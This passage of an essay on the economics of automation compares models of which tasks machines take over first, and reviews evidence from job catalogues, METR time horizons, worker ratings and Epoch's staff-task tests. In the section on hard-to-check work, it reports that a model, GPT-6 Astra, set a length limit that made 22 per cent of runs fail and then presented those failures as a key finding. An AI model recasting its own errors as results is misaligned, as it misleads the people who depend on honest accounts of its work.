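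The hypothesis assumes that programmers must write the rules, but machine-learning systems learn from examples. The 2003 paper gave driving through city traffic as an example of a nonroutine task. In *Rise of the Machines*, Feng and Graetz (2015) point out that machines have since proved able to drive, and to do parts of legal research and some kinds of medical diagnosis. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this by writing that such tasks did not yet lend themselves to computers. But because the set of nonroutine tasks changes with each new technology, the category is better at explaining past automation than at predicting what will be automated next.

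### Moravec's paradox and the cost of training

A ranking of tasks that doesn't shift with technology has to be based on the tasks themselves. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but hard to make them see and move as well as a small child. Feng and Graetz explain this paradox by distinguishing a task's intrinsic difficulty from its difficulty for people. Walking takes far more information processing than arithmetic, but people don't notice because they inherit the abilities they use for walking and have to learn arithmetic slowly.

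Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computation a machine needs, so their model allows a task's difficulty for machines to differ from its difficulty for people. Autor and Thompson allow for this only at the bottom of their ranking, where they place generic tasks that machines cannot do. Above that point, they still assume that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines.

Feng and Graetz used the distinction to model which tasks firms automate in *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation* (2020). Every task has a level of engineering complexity, which determines the cost of building a machine to do it. Some tasks require more training as complexity rises, while others rely on innate abilities such as sight, movement and speech, and require no training however complex they are. If two tasks are equally complex, firms automate the one that requires more training,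 because its workers are more expensive.

Suppose that contract review and ward cleaning are equally complex, and that a machine would cost $80 to do an hour of a person's work in either task. A lawyer costs $70 an hour and a cleaner $16, so at first people do both. If the cost of machines falls by a quarter, to $60, a machine replaces the lawyer. A machine doesn't replace the cleaner until its cost falls below $16, more than 80 per cent below the original $80. In this example, the task that requires years of training is automated before the one that almost anyone could start right away.

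Feng and Graetz place lawyers and researchers among the highly trained workers protected from automation, because their tasks are very complex as well as slow to learn. A specialist who diagnoses rare diseases is also protected, but only by the complexity of her work, since her long training makes replacing her more rewarding. A bookkeeper lacks this protection, because arithmetic takes people years to learn but is easy to automate.

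In the model, people differ mainly in how fast they learn. Slow learners take jobs that need little training, fast learners take the most demanding ones, and those in between become clerks and production workers. Machines therefore replace the middle group first. Economists call the result job polarisation, a decline in middle-wage jobs relative to both low-wage and high-wage ones.

Fast food shows how Feng and Graetz's model differs from the routine-task hypothesis of 2003. Assembling a burger takes a few simple steps in a controlled kitchen, and they point out that the technology to automate it already existed when they wrote. The task is routine in the sense that it can be programmed, so the hypothesis can't easily explain why people still did it. Their model explains it by the low wages of workers who need almost no training.

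The same incentive applies within a job. In their example of an online retailer's warehouse, software took over the trained work of deciding where to store each item and left people to walk, lift and pack. In Autor and Thompson's model, that change would open the job to anyone. Both models lead to the same result for warehouse staff, but only one explains why the firm automated the trained part.

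### Machines that enter in the middle

In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) order tasks by complexity and work out which ones machines will do. Any worker can do any task, but more skilled workers have a comparative advantage in more complex ones. Firms can buy as much capital as they like at a constant price. The main restriction is that, as tasks become more complex, machines' productivity relative to any given worker's first rises and then falls. Machines therefore always do one unbroken range of tasks.

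People keep the simplest task as long as

w₀ / ψ₀ < (1/q) / ψ_k

where w₀ is the wage of the least skilled worker, 1/q is the price of capital, and ψ₀ and ψ_k are how productive the worker and the machine are at that task. There are two ways for the condition to hold. Either the machine is bad at the task, as Polanyi and Moravec would lead one to expect, or the worker is cheap. At the other end of the line, the most skilled workers keep the hardest tasks because machines are relatively poor at them. Acemoglu and Loebbing prove that when people have the advantage at both ends in this sense, automation always begins somewhere in between.

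The table applies their comparison to the four tasks, with hypothetical costs for the work a person does in an hour. The cleaning machine costs much less here than in the previous example.

| Task | Person | Machine at first | Machine a quarter cheaper | Machine at half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cleaning | $16 | $30 | $22.50 | $15 |
| Bookkeeping entry | $22 | $10 | $7.50 | $5 |
| Contract review | $70 | $80 | $60 | $40 |
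| Diagnosis of a rare disease | $150 | $400 | $300 | $200 |

At first machines do only the bookkeeping. When they become a quarter cheaper they also review contracts, and at half price they clean the wards as well. By then they do everything below a single point on the line, as in the threshold models, although they reached the bottom last. (The table holds pay fixed, whereas pay adjusts in the full model.)

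Automation could also end differently. If the cleaning machine cost $80 at first, cleaning by hand would still be cheaper once the machine's price had halved. Once prices had fallen by two-thirds, the diagnosis machine would cost $133 and replace the specialist, and only the cleaner, of the four, would keep her work. Acemoglu and Loebbing allow for this outcome and a third, in which people keep the work at both ends indefinitely. When they fit the model to American wages in 1980 and the estimated effects of automation up to 2016, the conditions for automation to end at the bottom hold comfortably.

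Jobs that low wages protect from automation can be lost when wages rise. After the first price fall in the table, a minimum wage of $23 would make the cleaning machine worth buying. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulation, raising the American minimum wage from $10.35 to about $16 increases pay at the bottom by up to 10 per cent and cuts employment by about 10 per cent, with all the lost jobs at the bottom. Pay at the top falls by up to 5 per cent because the economy produces less. A shortage of low-skilled workers, for example after immigration rules tighten, has a similar but milder effect. When the simulation removes 3 per cent of the workforce, mostly from the bottom fifth, pay there rises by about 3 per cent and firms again use machines for the simplest tasks.

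While machines do only tasks in the middle of the range, the workers closest to those tasks do worst. Pay gaps narrow among workers below the automated tasks and widen among those above them. The average wage always rises, but early on, when machines do few tasks and add little to output, wages fall for workers near the automated tasks. Once automation reaches the bottom of the range, each further advance widens pay gaps among all workers, to the disadvantage of the least skilled.

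Acemoglu and Loebbing model AI as making machines better at tasks they don't yet do, but not at those they already do. They compare this with a fall in the cost of all machines that raises output by the same amount. Under AI, the lowest-paid workers do worse and the highest-paid do better, because automation spreads further towards the lowest-paid work. They present these results as preliminary, and the direction depends on the assumption that AI extends the pattern fitted to earlier machines. An AI much better at reviewing contracts than at cleaning hospital wards would put pressure on different workers.

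Acemoglu and Loebbing also use the model to correct a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 that automatic machines were the economic equivalent of slave labour and that anyone who competed with them would have to accept the same conditions. In the model, this happens only to workers whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks closely match the machine's. A clerk with the same strengths as accounting software has no better task to move to, whereas a cleaner does.

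### When checking costs more than doing

A hospital or law firm also has to check whether the machine did the task correctly. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu treat the cost of this check as the limit on useful automation. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a Californian state senator's public meeting, Wu (2026) divides tasks by whether anyone can measure their results. This division replaces the "old lens", in which automation climbs from the bottom of the organisation chart, and education, complexity and prestige protect a role.

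The model has two cost curves:

c_A = i / K

c_H = w × t / S

Tasks are ranked by how hard they are to automate, c_A is the cost of automating task i, and K is the available compute and knowledge. The cost of verifying the result, c_H, rises with the wage w and with the time t before an error comes to light, and falls with the checker's accumulated experience S. A firm automates a task if c_A is below w, and human checking is affordable if c_H is below a budget B.

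The first curve gives a familiar threshold, since machines can profitably do every task up to w × K. The second curve need not follow the ranking, so the tasks that people can't afford to check may lie anywhere in it. Suppose the wage is $100, experience is 10, and the budget is $50 a task. A ledger error found at the next reconciliation, four weeks later, costs $40 to guard against, while a flawed clause found in a dispute two years later costs $1,040. Hiring a checker with twice the experience at $250 would raise these costs to $50 and $1,300. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this increase the verification cost disease, which occurs because an expert's pay can rise faster than her speed.

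Bookkeeping entries are cheap to automate and to check, so machines make them and people check a sample. Hospital cleaning is easy to check with a swab but still expensive to automate, so people do it. Contract review can be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. In the model, such work falls in a "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms use machines anyway because they keep the savings while clients and the public bear much of the risk. A lawyer can still earn a good living from contract review by taking responsibility for the result. A machine makes a diagnosis if a laboratory test can confirm it quickly. If no such test exists and few cases are on record, automating and checking are both expensive, and the specialist keeps the task.

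Under these assumptions, training and prestige don't protect pay. The price of a complex task with quickly measurable results falls to about the cost of the compute that performs it, however long people spent learning to do it. Experts can speed this up themselves. For example, a specialist who writes down how she reached each diagnosis adds to K and so makes her own task easier to automate, which Catalini, Hui and Wu call the "Codifier's Curse".

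The verification formula is cruder than the idea behind it because it treats the wait for an error to appear as the cost of checking, although a lawyer can reread a contract in an hour. The model accounts for her quick check only by giving her more experience. The numbers above are hypothetical, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* likewise assumes its wages, budgets and delays instead of estimating them.

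The boundary also moves whenever someone invents a test that a machine can run reliably, because the model counts such checking as execution. Only the checking that machines can't do reliably limits automation. Catalini, Hui and Wu doubt that firms can remove this limit by having one AI system check another, because the two may share blind spots. If AI systems with different weaknesses could catch each other's mistakes, human checkers would lose much of their protection from automation.

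### Lending expertise to less-trained workers

*Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) asks whether AI could let more people do expert tasks, rather than which of those tasks machines will take. Autor contrasts AI with earlier computers, which followed rules perfectly but lacked judgement. Those computers replaced bookkeepers and typists, and made information easier to obtain for the doctors and lawyers who acted on it. AI, he argues, is unreliable with facts and rules but good at learning from examples what nobody can spell out. It could therefore support judgement and help people without elite training make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and professors.

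Autor takes his main example from before AI. American nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only physicians could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay in 2022 was $125,900. Electronic records helped them make better decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. Nurses and doctors created training programmes and certification, and won changes to the law despite opposition from the American Medical Association. The example shows that people with less training can take over expert work and be well paid for it, but it is weaker evidence that technology alone will bring this about.

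AI can extend expertise in this way only if the worker already has some. Autor compares AI to a video on replacing a fuse box, which is useful to an electrician but dangerous for an amateur, who won't know what to do when the wiring differs from what the video shows. He also cites an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, because the radiologists often overrode confident predictions and followed uncertain ones.

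His argument implies changes to the top two of the four tasks. Software already does the bookkeeping entries. People still clean the wards, and their pay is low because many others can do the job. A paralegal with AI reviews ordinary contracts and passes the strange ones to a lawyer. A nurse practitioner with AI recognises more of the rare diseases she sees, and a specialist takes the cases that don't fit.

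Autor himself raises the objection that this devalues expertise, since "if everyone is expert, no one is expert". On Autor and Thompson's ladder, for example, a fifth of workers can do a task at 0.8. If AI adds 0.2 to the level of everyone who already has at least 0.5, two-fifths can do it. The newcomers gain and the established experts become less scarce, but the task still carries a premium. If AI adds 0.8 to everyone, all workers qualify and the premium disappears.

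Autor replies that demand for health care, education and software is almost limitless, that ageing countries will run short of workers before they run short of jobs, and that innovation also creates new expertise. Air traffic controllers, for example, could do little without radar and two-way radio. The first two replies mostly concern the number of jobs, while the objection concerns pay. The third does concern pay, but Autor concedes that automation has recently outpaced new work, and that people whose expertise loses value are unlikely to be those whose expertise becomes newly valuable.

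He wants part of what the objection describes. He hopes that AI will weaken doctors' and lawyers' control over their services and make those services cheaper, which means lower pay for some experts. He fears a world where people supply only undifferentiated labour. The disagreement is therefore about whether a foundation of training will stay necessary. It will as long as someone has to take over when a case goes wrong. If an AI agent can handle those cases alone, as in Ide and Talamàs's model of autonomous AI, the hospital has little reason to pay the nurse for the same judgement.

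### Which threshold results depend on the order

The accounts largely agree on bookkeeping and disagree most about contract review and diagnosis.

| Account | Bookkeeping entry | Hospital cleaning | Contract review | Rare diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and Thompson's ladder | Machine, first | People, always | Lawyer, until the threshold arrives | Specialist, longest of the experts |
| Autor and colleagues | Machine | People | Lawyer, helped by computers | Specialist, helped by computers |
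| Feng and Graetz | Machine | People, while they are cheap | Machine before cleaning, if equally complex | Specialist, while machines are costly |
| Acemoglu and Loebbing | Machine, first | People, until machines are cheap enough | Machine, as the middle expands | Specialist, in the fitted model |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Machine, checked by people | People | Machine, often unchecked | Machine if a test confirms it, otherwise specialist |
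| Autor | Machine | People | Paralegal with AI | Nurse practitioner with AI, then specialist |

Results that depend only on the amount of automation hold regardless of the order in which tasks are automated. In the economy with ten equally weighted tasks, workers receive half of all income when machines do any five of them. The displacement and productivity effects work as before. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's basic model also still occurs, because it depends on how many tasks remain for people and how fast firms build machines.

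Autor and Thompson's rule about jobs also still holds. A lawyer still gains when software takes over her filing, and still faces new competitors when it takes over her hardest task. In Feng and Graetz's model, she has even more reason to worry about losing the hardest task, because firms have an incentive to automate the work that needs the most training.

A worker's rank, however, no longer predicts whether they are safe from automation. When automation starts with the least expert tasks, the most expert workers are displaced last and pay gaps widen steadily. Neither result holds while machines do only mid-level tasks, and the first fails altogether if machines take over diagnosis before cleaning. Both results return if automation later spreads to the least expert tasks, as in Acemoglu and Loebbing's fitted model, so a forecast based on rank could be wrong for one wave of automation and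 right for the next.

The models also differ in what protects the work displaced workers can fall back on. In Autor and Thompson's model, people keep generic work whatever it pays. In the models of Feng and Graetz and of Acemoglu and Loebbing, people keep the simplest tasks partly because the pay is low, so policies that raise the pay weaken the protection against automation.

In Autor and Thompson's model, workers just above the automation threshold get a raise as it approaches. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's, workers just outside the automated range do worse than everyone further away. This apparent conflict comes from the barrier between workers, which is hard in the first model and soft in the second, and not from the order in which tasks are automated. Changes in pay among the workers nearest to the machines are therefore evidence about whether expertise is hierarchical, whichever end of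 the task range automation starts from.

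## In what order have machines taken over tasks?

To test whether machines take over tasks from the bottom upward, researchers first have to rank the tasks, which they do in three ways. Human training ranks tasks by how long people need to learn them, and it comes closest to Autor and Thompson's ladder of expertise. Human time ranks them by how long a skilled person takes to do a task once. Machine difficulty ranks them by how much computation or engineering a machine needs to do them.

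Ranking tasks by human training, human time or machine difficulty often gives different orders. Comparing two copies of a thousand-page directory takes a person weeks but almost no training, and software does it in seconds. If tasks are ranked by machine difficulty, machines take them over from the bottom up by definition, so evidence can count against a bottom-up order only if tasks are ranked by human training or human time.

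### Tasks that left American jobs between 1977 and 2018

Autor and Thompson compared the tasks listed for 303 American occupations in two official catalogues, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 O\*NET database. Because the catalogues describe the same task in different words, they used a language model to turn each description into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and set the cut-off for a match by checking 600 pairs by hand. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added.

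They then had GPT-4.1 sort the tasks into three types: abstract (requiring problem-solving or judgement), routine and manual. They checked 100 tasks by hand and agreed with its choice 89 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on whether each task counts once or in proportion to the number of people who did it.

| | Abstract | Routine | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks in 1977, raw count | 33% | 50% | 16% |
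| Removed by 2018, raw count | 20% | 66% | 14% |
| Added by 2018, raw count | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| All tasks in 1977, weighted by employment | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Removed by 2018, weighted by employment | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| Added by 2018, weighted by employment | 72% | 21% | 8% |

By raw count, routine tasks made up a much larger share of the removed tasks than of all tasks in 1977, and abstract tasks made up a smaller share. When tasks are weighted by employment, both types were slightly overrepresented among the removed tasks, abstract tasks a little more than routine ones.

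The gap arises because many of the removed routine tasks belonged to small occupations. Suppose a trade with 1,000 workers loses eight routine tasks and an occupation with a million workers loses two abstract ones. Routine tasks make up 80 per cent of the removed tasks by raw count, but nearly all of the removed tasks are abstract when weighted by employment. The weighted figures are therefore a better guide to how many people's work changed.

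Abstract tasks disappeared at about the same rate as routine ones, which doesn't fit the threshold assumption well. If abstract tasks need the most expertise, a threshold rising from the bottom should have reached them last. Manual tasks, many of which take little training, disappeared at about half the rate that their share of 1977 work would suggest. That fits equally well with Autor and Thompson's assumption that machines can't do generic tasks and with Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, in which automation starts in the middle.

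However, the three types are only a rough guide to expertise, since a routine task such as reconciling accounts can take years of schooling. Autor and Thompson also score expertise directly, by how rare and specialised the words in a task's description are. From these scores, they infer that most routine tasks needed less expertise than the average task in their occupation, but that in many occupations the routine tasks needed more expertise than the others.

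A rising automation threshold could lower average expertise in some occupations and raise it in others. In the expertise model, a low-ranked occupation loses its few expert tasks and keeps the generic ones, so its average expertise falls. A high-ranked occupation first loses its easier expert tasks, so its average rises. Autor and Thompson's results for 12 broad occupational groups, which include the effect of added tasks, fit this only loosely. Average expertise fell in just two groups (farming and mining; cleaning and protective services), both of which started low. But it rose in health services, which started lowest, and rose most in clerical work, which started below average.

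A removed task was also not necessarily automated. In 1977, file clerks might operate a keypunch to enter data on cards. That task counts as removed, and entering data into a computer counts as added, although a person still enters the data. Some other tasks were removed because the work moved abroad. The figures therefore measure how American jobs changed, and automation accounts for only part of that change.

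### Does success fall as tasks get longer?

Tests of current AI can separate what machines can do from what firms have chosen to automate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ranks tasks by how long they take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve of success against human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

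The horizon behaves much like an automation threshold. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and for these there is strong evidence that machines have become able to do tasks in order of how long they take people, shortest first.

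In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern across the wider economy. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 of O\*NET's 18,786 tasks on which a language model might save at least a tenth of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,800 ratings.

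A score of 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits. The models reached it 60 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the answers were better than an average worker's. Success fell slowly as tasks got longer, with the fitted curve giving 63 per cent for a task that takes a person an hour and 57 per cent for one that takes ten. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's 2025 data, the slope was four times as steep.

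The table shows what the two slopes imply for a hypothetical model that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks.

| Human time | Success with METR's slope | Success with the slope from workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 75% | 57% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 43% |
| 100 hours | 10% | 37% |

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave, because a small improvement takes an AI model from usually failing to usually succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. They call the flat pattern a rising tide, because success improves on short and long tasks together. The threshold models describe an extreme wave, in which machines always succeed on tasks below I and always fail on tasks above it.

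On a flat curve, the threshold is hard to locate. Suppose one firm can use AI only on tasks where it succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time, while another accepts 60 per cent. With METR's slope, the stricter firm has to limit AI to tasks about two-fifths as long as the other firm's. With the flat slope, the limit is one forty-third as long. So a small difference in the reliability a firm needs can matter more than years of progress along the ranking.

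The flat curve also explains why two measures of the speed of progress differ so much. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60 per cent to over 70 per cent. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. But the length of task that models complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, because a slight rise in a nearly flat curve greatly increases the task length at which it crosses that rate. Mertens and colleagues consider the change in success rates the better measure.

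If the trend continues, models will succeed on 88 to 97 per cent of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat that as an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power to slow. But the newest models in their study date from August 2025, and METR's time horizons have grown quickly since then.

### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Leaving out METR's very short tasks barely changes the slope. Workers' estimates of how long tasks take are surely imprecise, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Fitting a separate curve for each model doesn't make the curves much steeper either. The remaining explanation is that the kind of work differs. METR's tasks mostly have one correct result, such as finding a subtle bug, while workers'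 tasks vary more and allow many acceptable answers.

Their model of the slope suggests why this matters. A task contains N critical steps, each of which depends on the last, so one fatal error ruins the result. The number of steps grows with human time T according to

N = N₀ × T^γ

where N₀ sets how many dependent steps a short task has and γ (gamma) sets how fast that number grows with length. The slope of the success curve is proportional to γ. If γ were 1 for METR's tasks, a task ten times as long would have ten times as many dependent steps. A slope a quarter as steep would then put γ at 0.25 for workers' tasks, provided that chance errors vary equally in both settings, and a task ten times as long would have only 1.8 times as many dependent steps. A long report may take a week because it has many separate parts, and a mistake in one part need not spoil the others.

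The design of the survey may also have made long tasks easier. Each example had to fit into about 150 words, including all the necessary information, and the models could write no more than 700 words. In a real job, much of a week spent on a report may go into finding out what the client wants and collecting the figures. Mertens and colleagues accept that their examples leave out work that involves opening files, using software or talking repeatedly to other people. The flat curve is therefore evidence about writing a good answer from a complete brief.

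Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, count the steps directly. They took records of AI agents at work on 43 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and grouped the agents' clicks and commands into meaningful steps, such as "edit layout and theme". The number of steps is the task's complexity. An agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen level:

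Autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

where SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps and H is the required rate. They found that success drops sharply as the number of steps grows, even in software engineering, where agents do best.

This supports the view that machines take over tasks in order of increasing difficulty for machines, although the definition of autonomy partly assumes that order. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 per cent of one-step tasks, 70 per cent of two-step tasks and 85 per cent of three-step tasks. With H at 80 per cent, its autonomy is 3, even though it falls below H on two-step tasks. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern, in which agents struggle to find information and to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

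They also argue against ranking tasks by human time, because it mixes the demands of the task with differences between people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's results, also concludes that human time may not be the best label for a task's difficulty, and that the method is hard to extend beyond 30 hours. The study estimated the AI models' abilities with a Rasch model, a statistical method from test design that scores ability and difficulty on the same scale. The results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, so the order of the AI models is more secure than the order of the tasks.

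The ranking is least reliable for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that it estimated would take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. An estimate from early 2026 put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

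Benchmarks also cover the labour market unevenly. Wang and colleagues found that most of them test programming and mathematics, a field with 7.6 per cent of American employment. Management, which they estimate is 88 per cent digital work, accounts for only 1.4 per cent of the test examples, and legal work accounts for 0.3 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude. A single horizon therefore can't serve as the threshold for the whole economy.

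### The two ends of the training scale

Few tasks require more human training than proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that was found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

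METR ranks tasks by how long they take humans, so it can't rank this one, which nobody had ever completed. In the hierarchy of expertise, the task belongs above every living mathematician. Alpöge guided much of the approach, so the proof shows an expert working with a machine that eventually surpassed him. It doesn't show that AI can do the rest of a mathematician's job, such as choosing which problems deserve attention.

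*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Moravec's paradox persists in a milder form than in 1988, since models now usually see correctly but still not dependably.

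Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had got wrong, so models would probably do better on a random selection of easy questions. But in the same month that AI found a proof of a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 167 years, the best models still failed some questions that need no training. Machines therefore haven't taken over tasks strictly in order of how much training people need to do them. They may still become reliable at simple tasks before complex ones on average.

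The workers' ratings give some support to the lenient version. Mertens and colleagues report success rates of 55 to 56 per cent in management, science, computing and engineering jobs, and 65 to 69 per cent in food preparation, cleaning, repair and healthcare support. But the models' success rate was also 65 per cent on tasks from the jobs of healthcare practitioners, who train for years. Legal work had the lowest rate, 50 per cent. These figures cover only the parts of each job that a text answer can address, so the high rate for cleaners covers their paperwork but not the cleaning.

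People tend to use AI for work that needs more training than average. The Anthropic Economic Index matches samples of conversations with Claude to occupational tasks. In its January 2026 report, these tasks needed a little over 14 years of schooling on average, compared with about 13 for tasks across the economy. Claude itself estimated the years of schooling. People who use chatbots at work are also disproportionately office workers with degrees, who bring their own tasks. The figures are therefore evidence that AI has entered skilled work early, but they are weak evidence of which tasks it can do without help.

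### Work that is hard to check

A computer can also check the results of both the proof and the software tasks. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and this works best where answers are easy to check. METR's November 2026 update therefore added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the test designs useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. However, the models' test designs had improved from clearly below METR's standard a year earlier to around the borderline.

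Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a similar experiment on its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The group gave these to six models and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Each of those pieces of work would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it.

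Many of the models' mistakes were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked to design one in the same style, included too much information. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, although both skills take people years to learn.

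One result looks like a threshold rising through a job. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Because Epoch removes tasks that AI masters, the test can't register their automation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

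Epoch's 11 tasks are a very small sample from a narrow kind of research work. But the results match METR's on the main point, that a task's place in the order of automation depends on how clearly someone can define and check it. Wu, Catalini and Hui's account of verification, in which firms automate the work they can afford to check, predicts this better than ranking tasks by the training they require.

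### From single tasks to whole projects

Workers' ratings and METR's tests measure success at one task at a time, while clients usually pay for a whole project. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 thirteen months later, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

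Gradual improvement on single tasks could have produced this pattern, although it looks like a crashing wave. Suppose a project has ten parts, a client rejects it if any part is bad, and an agent has the same, independent chance of success on each part. A success rate of 69 per cent per part gives about 2.5 per cent for whole projects, and a rate of 91.5 per cent gives about 41 per cent. Real projects are less regular, and an agent that makes one mistake is probably more likely to make another. But the arithmetic is the same as in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, where one bad part lowers the value of all the others.

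Whether automation seems gradual or sudden to a worker may therefore depend on how she sells her work. A translator paid by the page could see AI get slightly better at translating her pages every month, while a freelance designer who delivers complete campaigns could see AI agents fail at nearly all of them for years before she loses a large part of her market within a single year.

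## Have pay and employment moved as the expertise model predicts?

In 1980 the United States had 1.62 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, who earned about $13.07 an hour. By 2018 there were 1.11 million, and their inflation-adjusted pay had risen to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Computers took over many routine tasks in both occupations, so a forecast based on an index of automatable tasks would be much the same for both.

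Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Software took over recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, which left bookkeepers with problems and decisions that take training. Inventory clerks, however, kept mainly the simple work of counting and stocking.

The model predicts pay and employment relative to the rest of the economy. Average pay rose by about a quarter over the same years, so bookkeeping clerks' pay rose only about 10 per cent relative to the average, while inventory clerks' fell about 30 per cent. Bookkeeping clerks became fewer as their relative pay rose, which suggests that fewer people could do the job, since lower demand for bookkeeping would normally have reduced both pay and employment. Inventory clerks became more numerous as their relative pay fell, which suggests that more people could do theirs. Two occupations can only illustrate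 the idea, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303.

### Scoring expertise by rare words

Autor and Thompson score how much expertise a task requires by the words in its official description. People who often discuss the same thing tend to coin a short word for it. An economist can say "elasticity" to a colleague but has to explain the idea to a stranger. A task whose description uses such a word probably requires specialised knowledge.

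The scores come from a 1995 guide to word frequency, based on 60,000 samples of texts used in American schools and colleges. A word's expertise is

100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is how often the word occurs per million words, reduced if it occurs in only a few subjects. Each ten points therefore means that a word is ten times rarer. "Luminance" scores 69.5 and "color" 39, because "luminance" is about 1,000 times rarer. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it loses some of its score because it turns up in law, literature and medicine alike.

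Autor and Thompson average the scores over the words in each task, then over the tasks in each occupation. They express the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely occupations differ. When workers are ranked by their occupation's expertise, proofreaders (−0.41) are a quarter of the way up and electricians (0.91) are three-quarters of the way up.

Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 log points more in 2018. For small differences, a log point is close to one per cent. Among occupations in the same broad group whose workers had similar education, the gap was still 7 log points in 1980 and 12 in 2018.

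Individual scores can be badly wrong. Dental assistants score 2.11, well above computer scientists at 1.33, although they earn less than half as much. Managers score too low because their tasks are described vaguely, with phrases such as "improve efficiency", and among managers the more expert occupations appear to pay less. Physicists' tasks can also score too low, because a phrase such as "physical testing of materials" contains no rare words. Old-fashioned words make scores too high. Autor and Thompson correct some of these errors by checking the scores against a list of 3,000 words that American ten-year-olds know.

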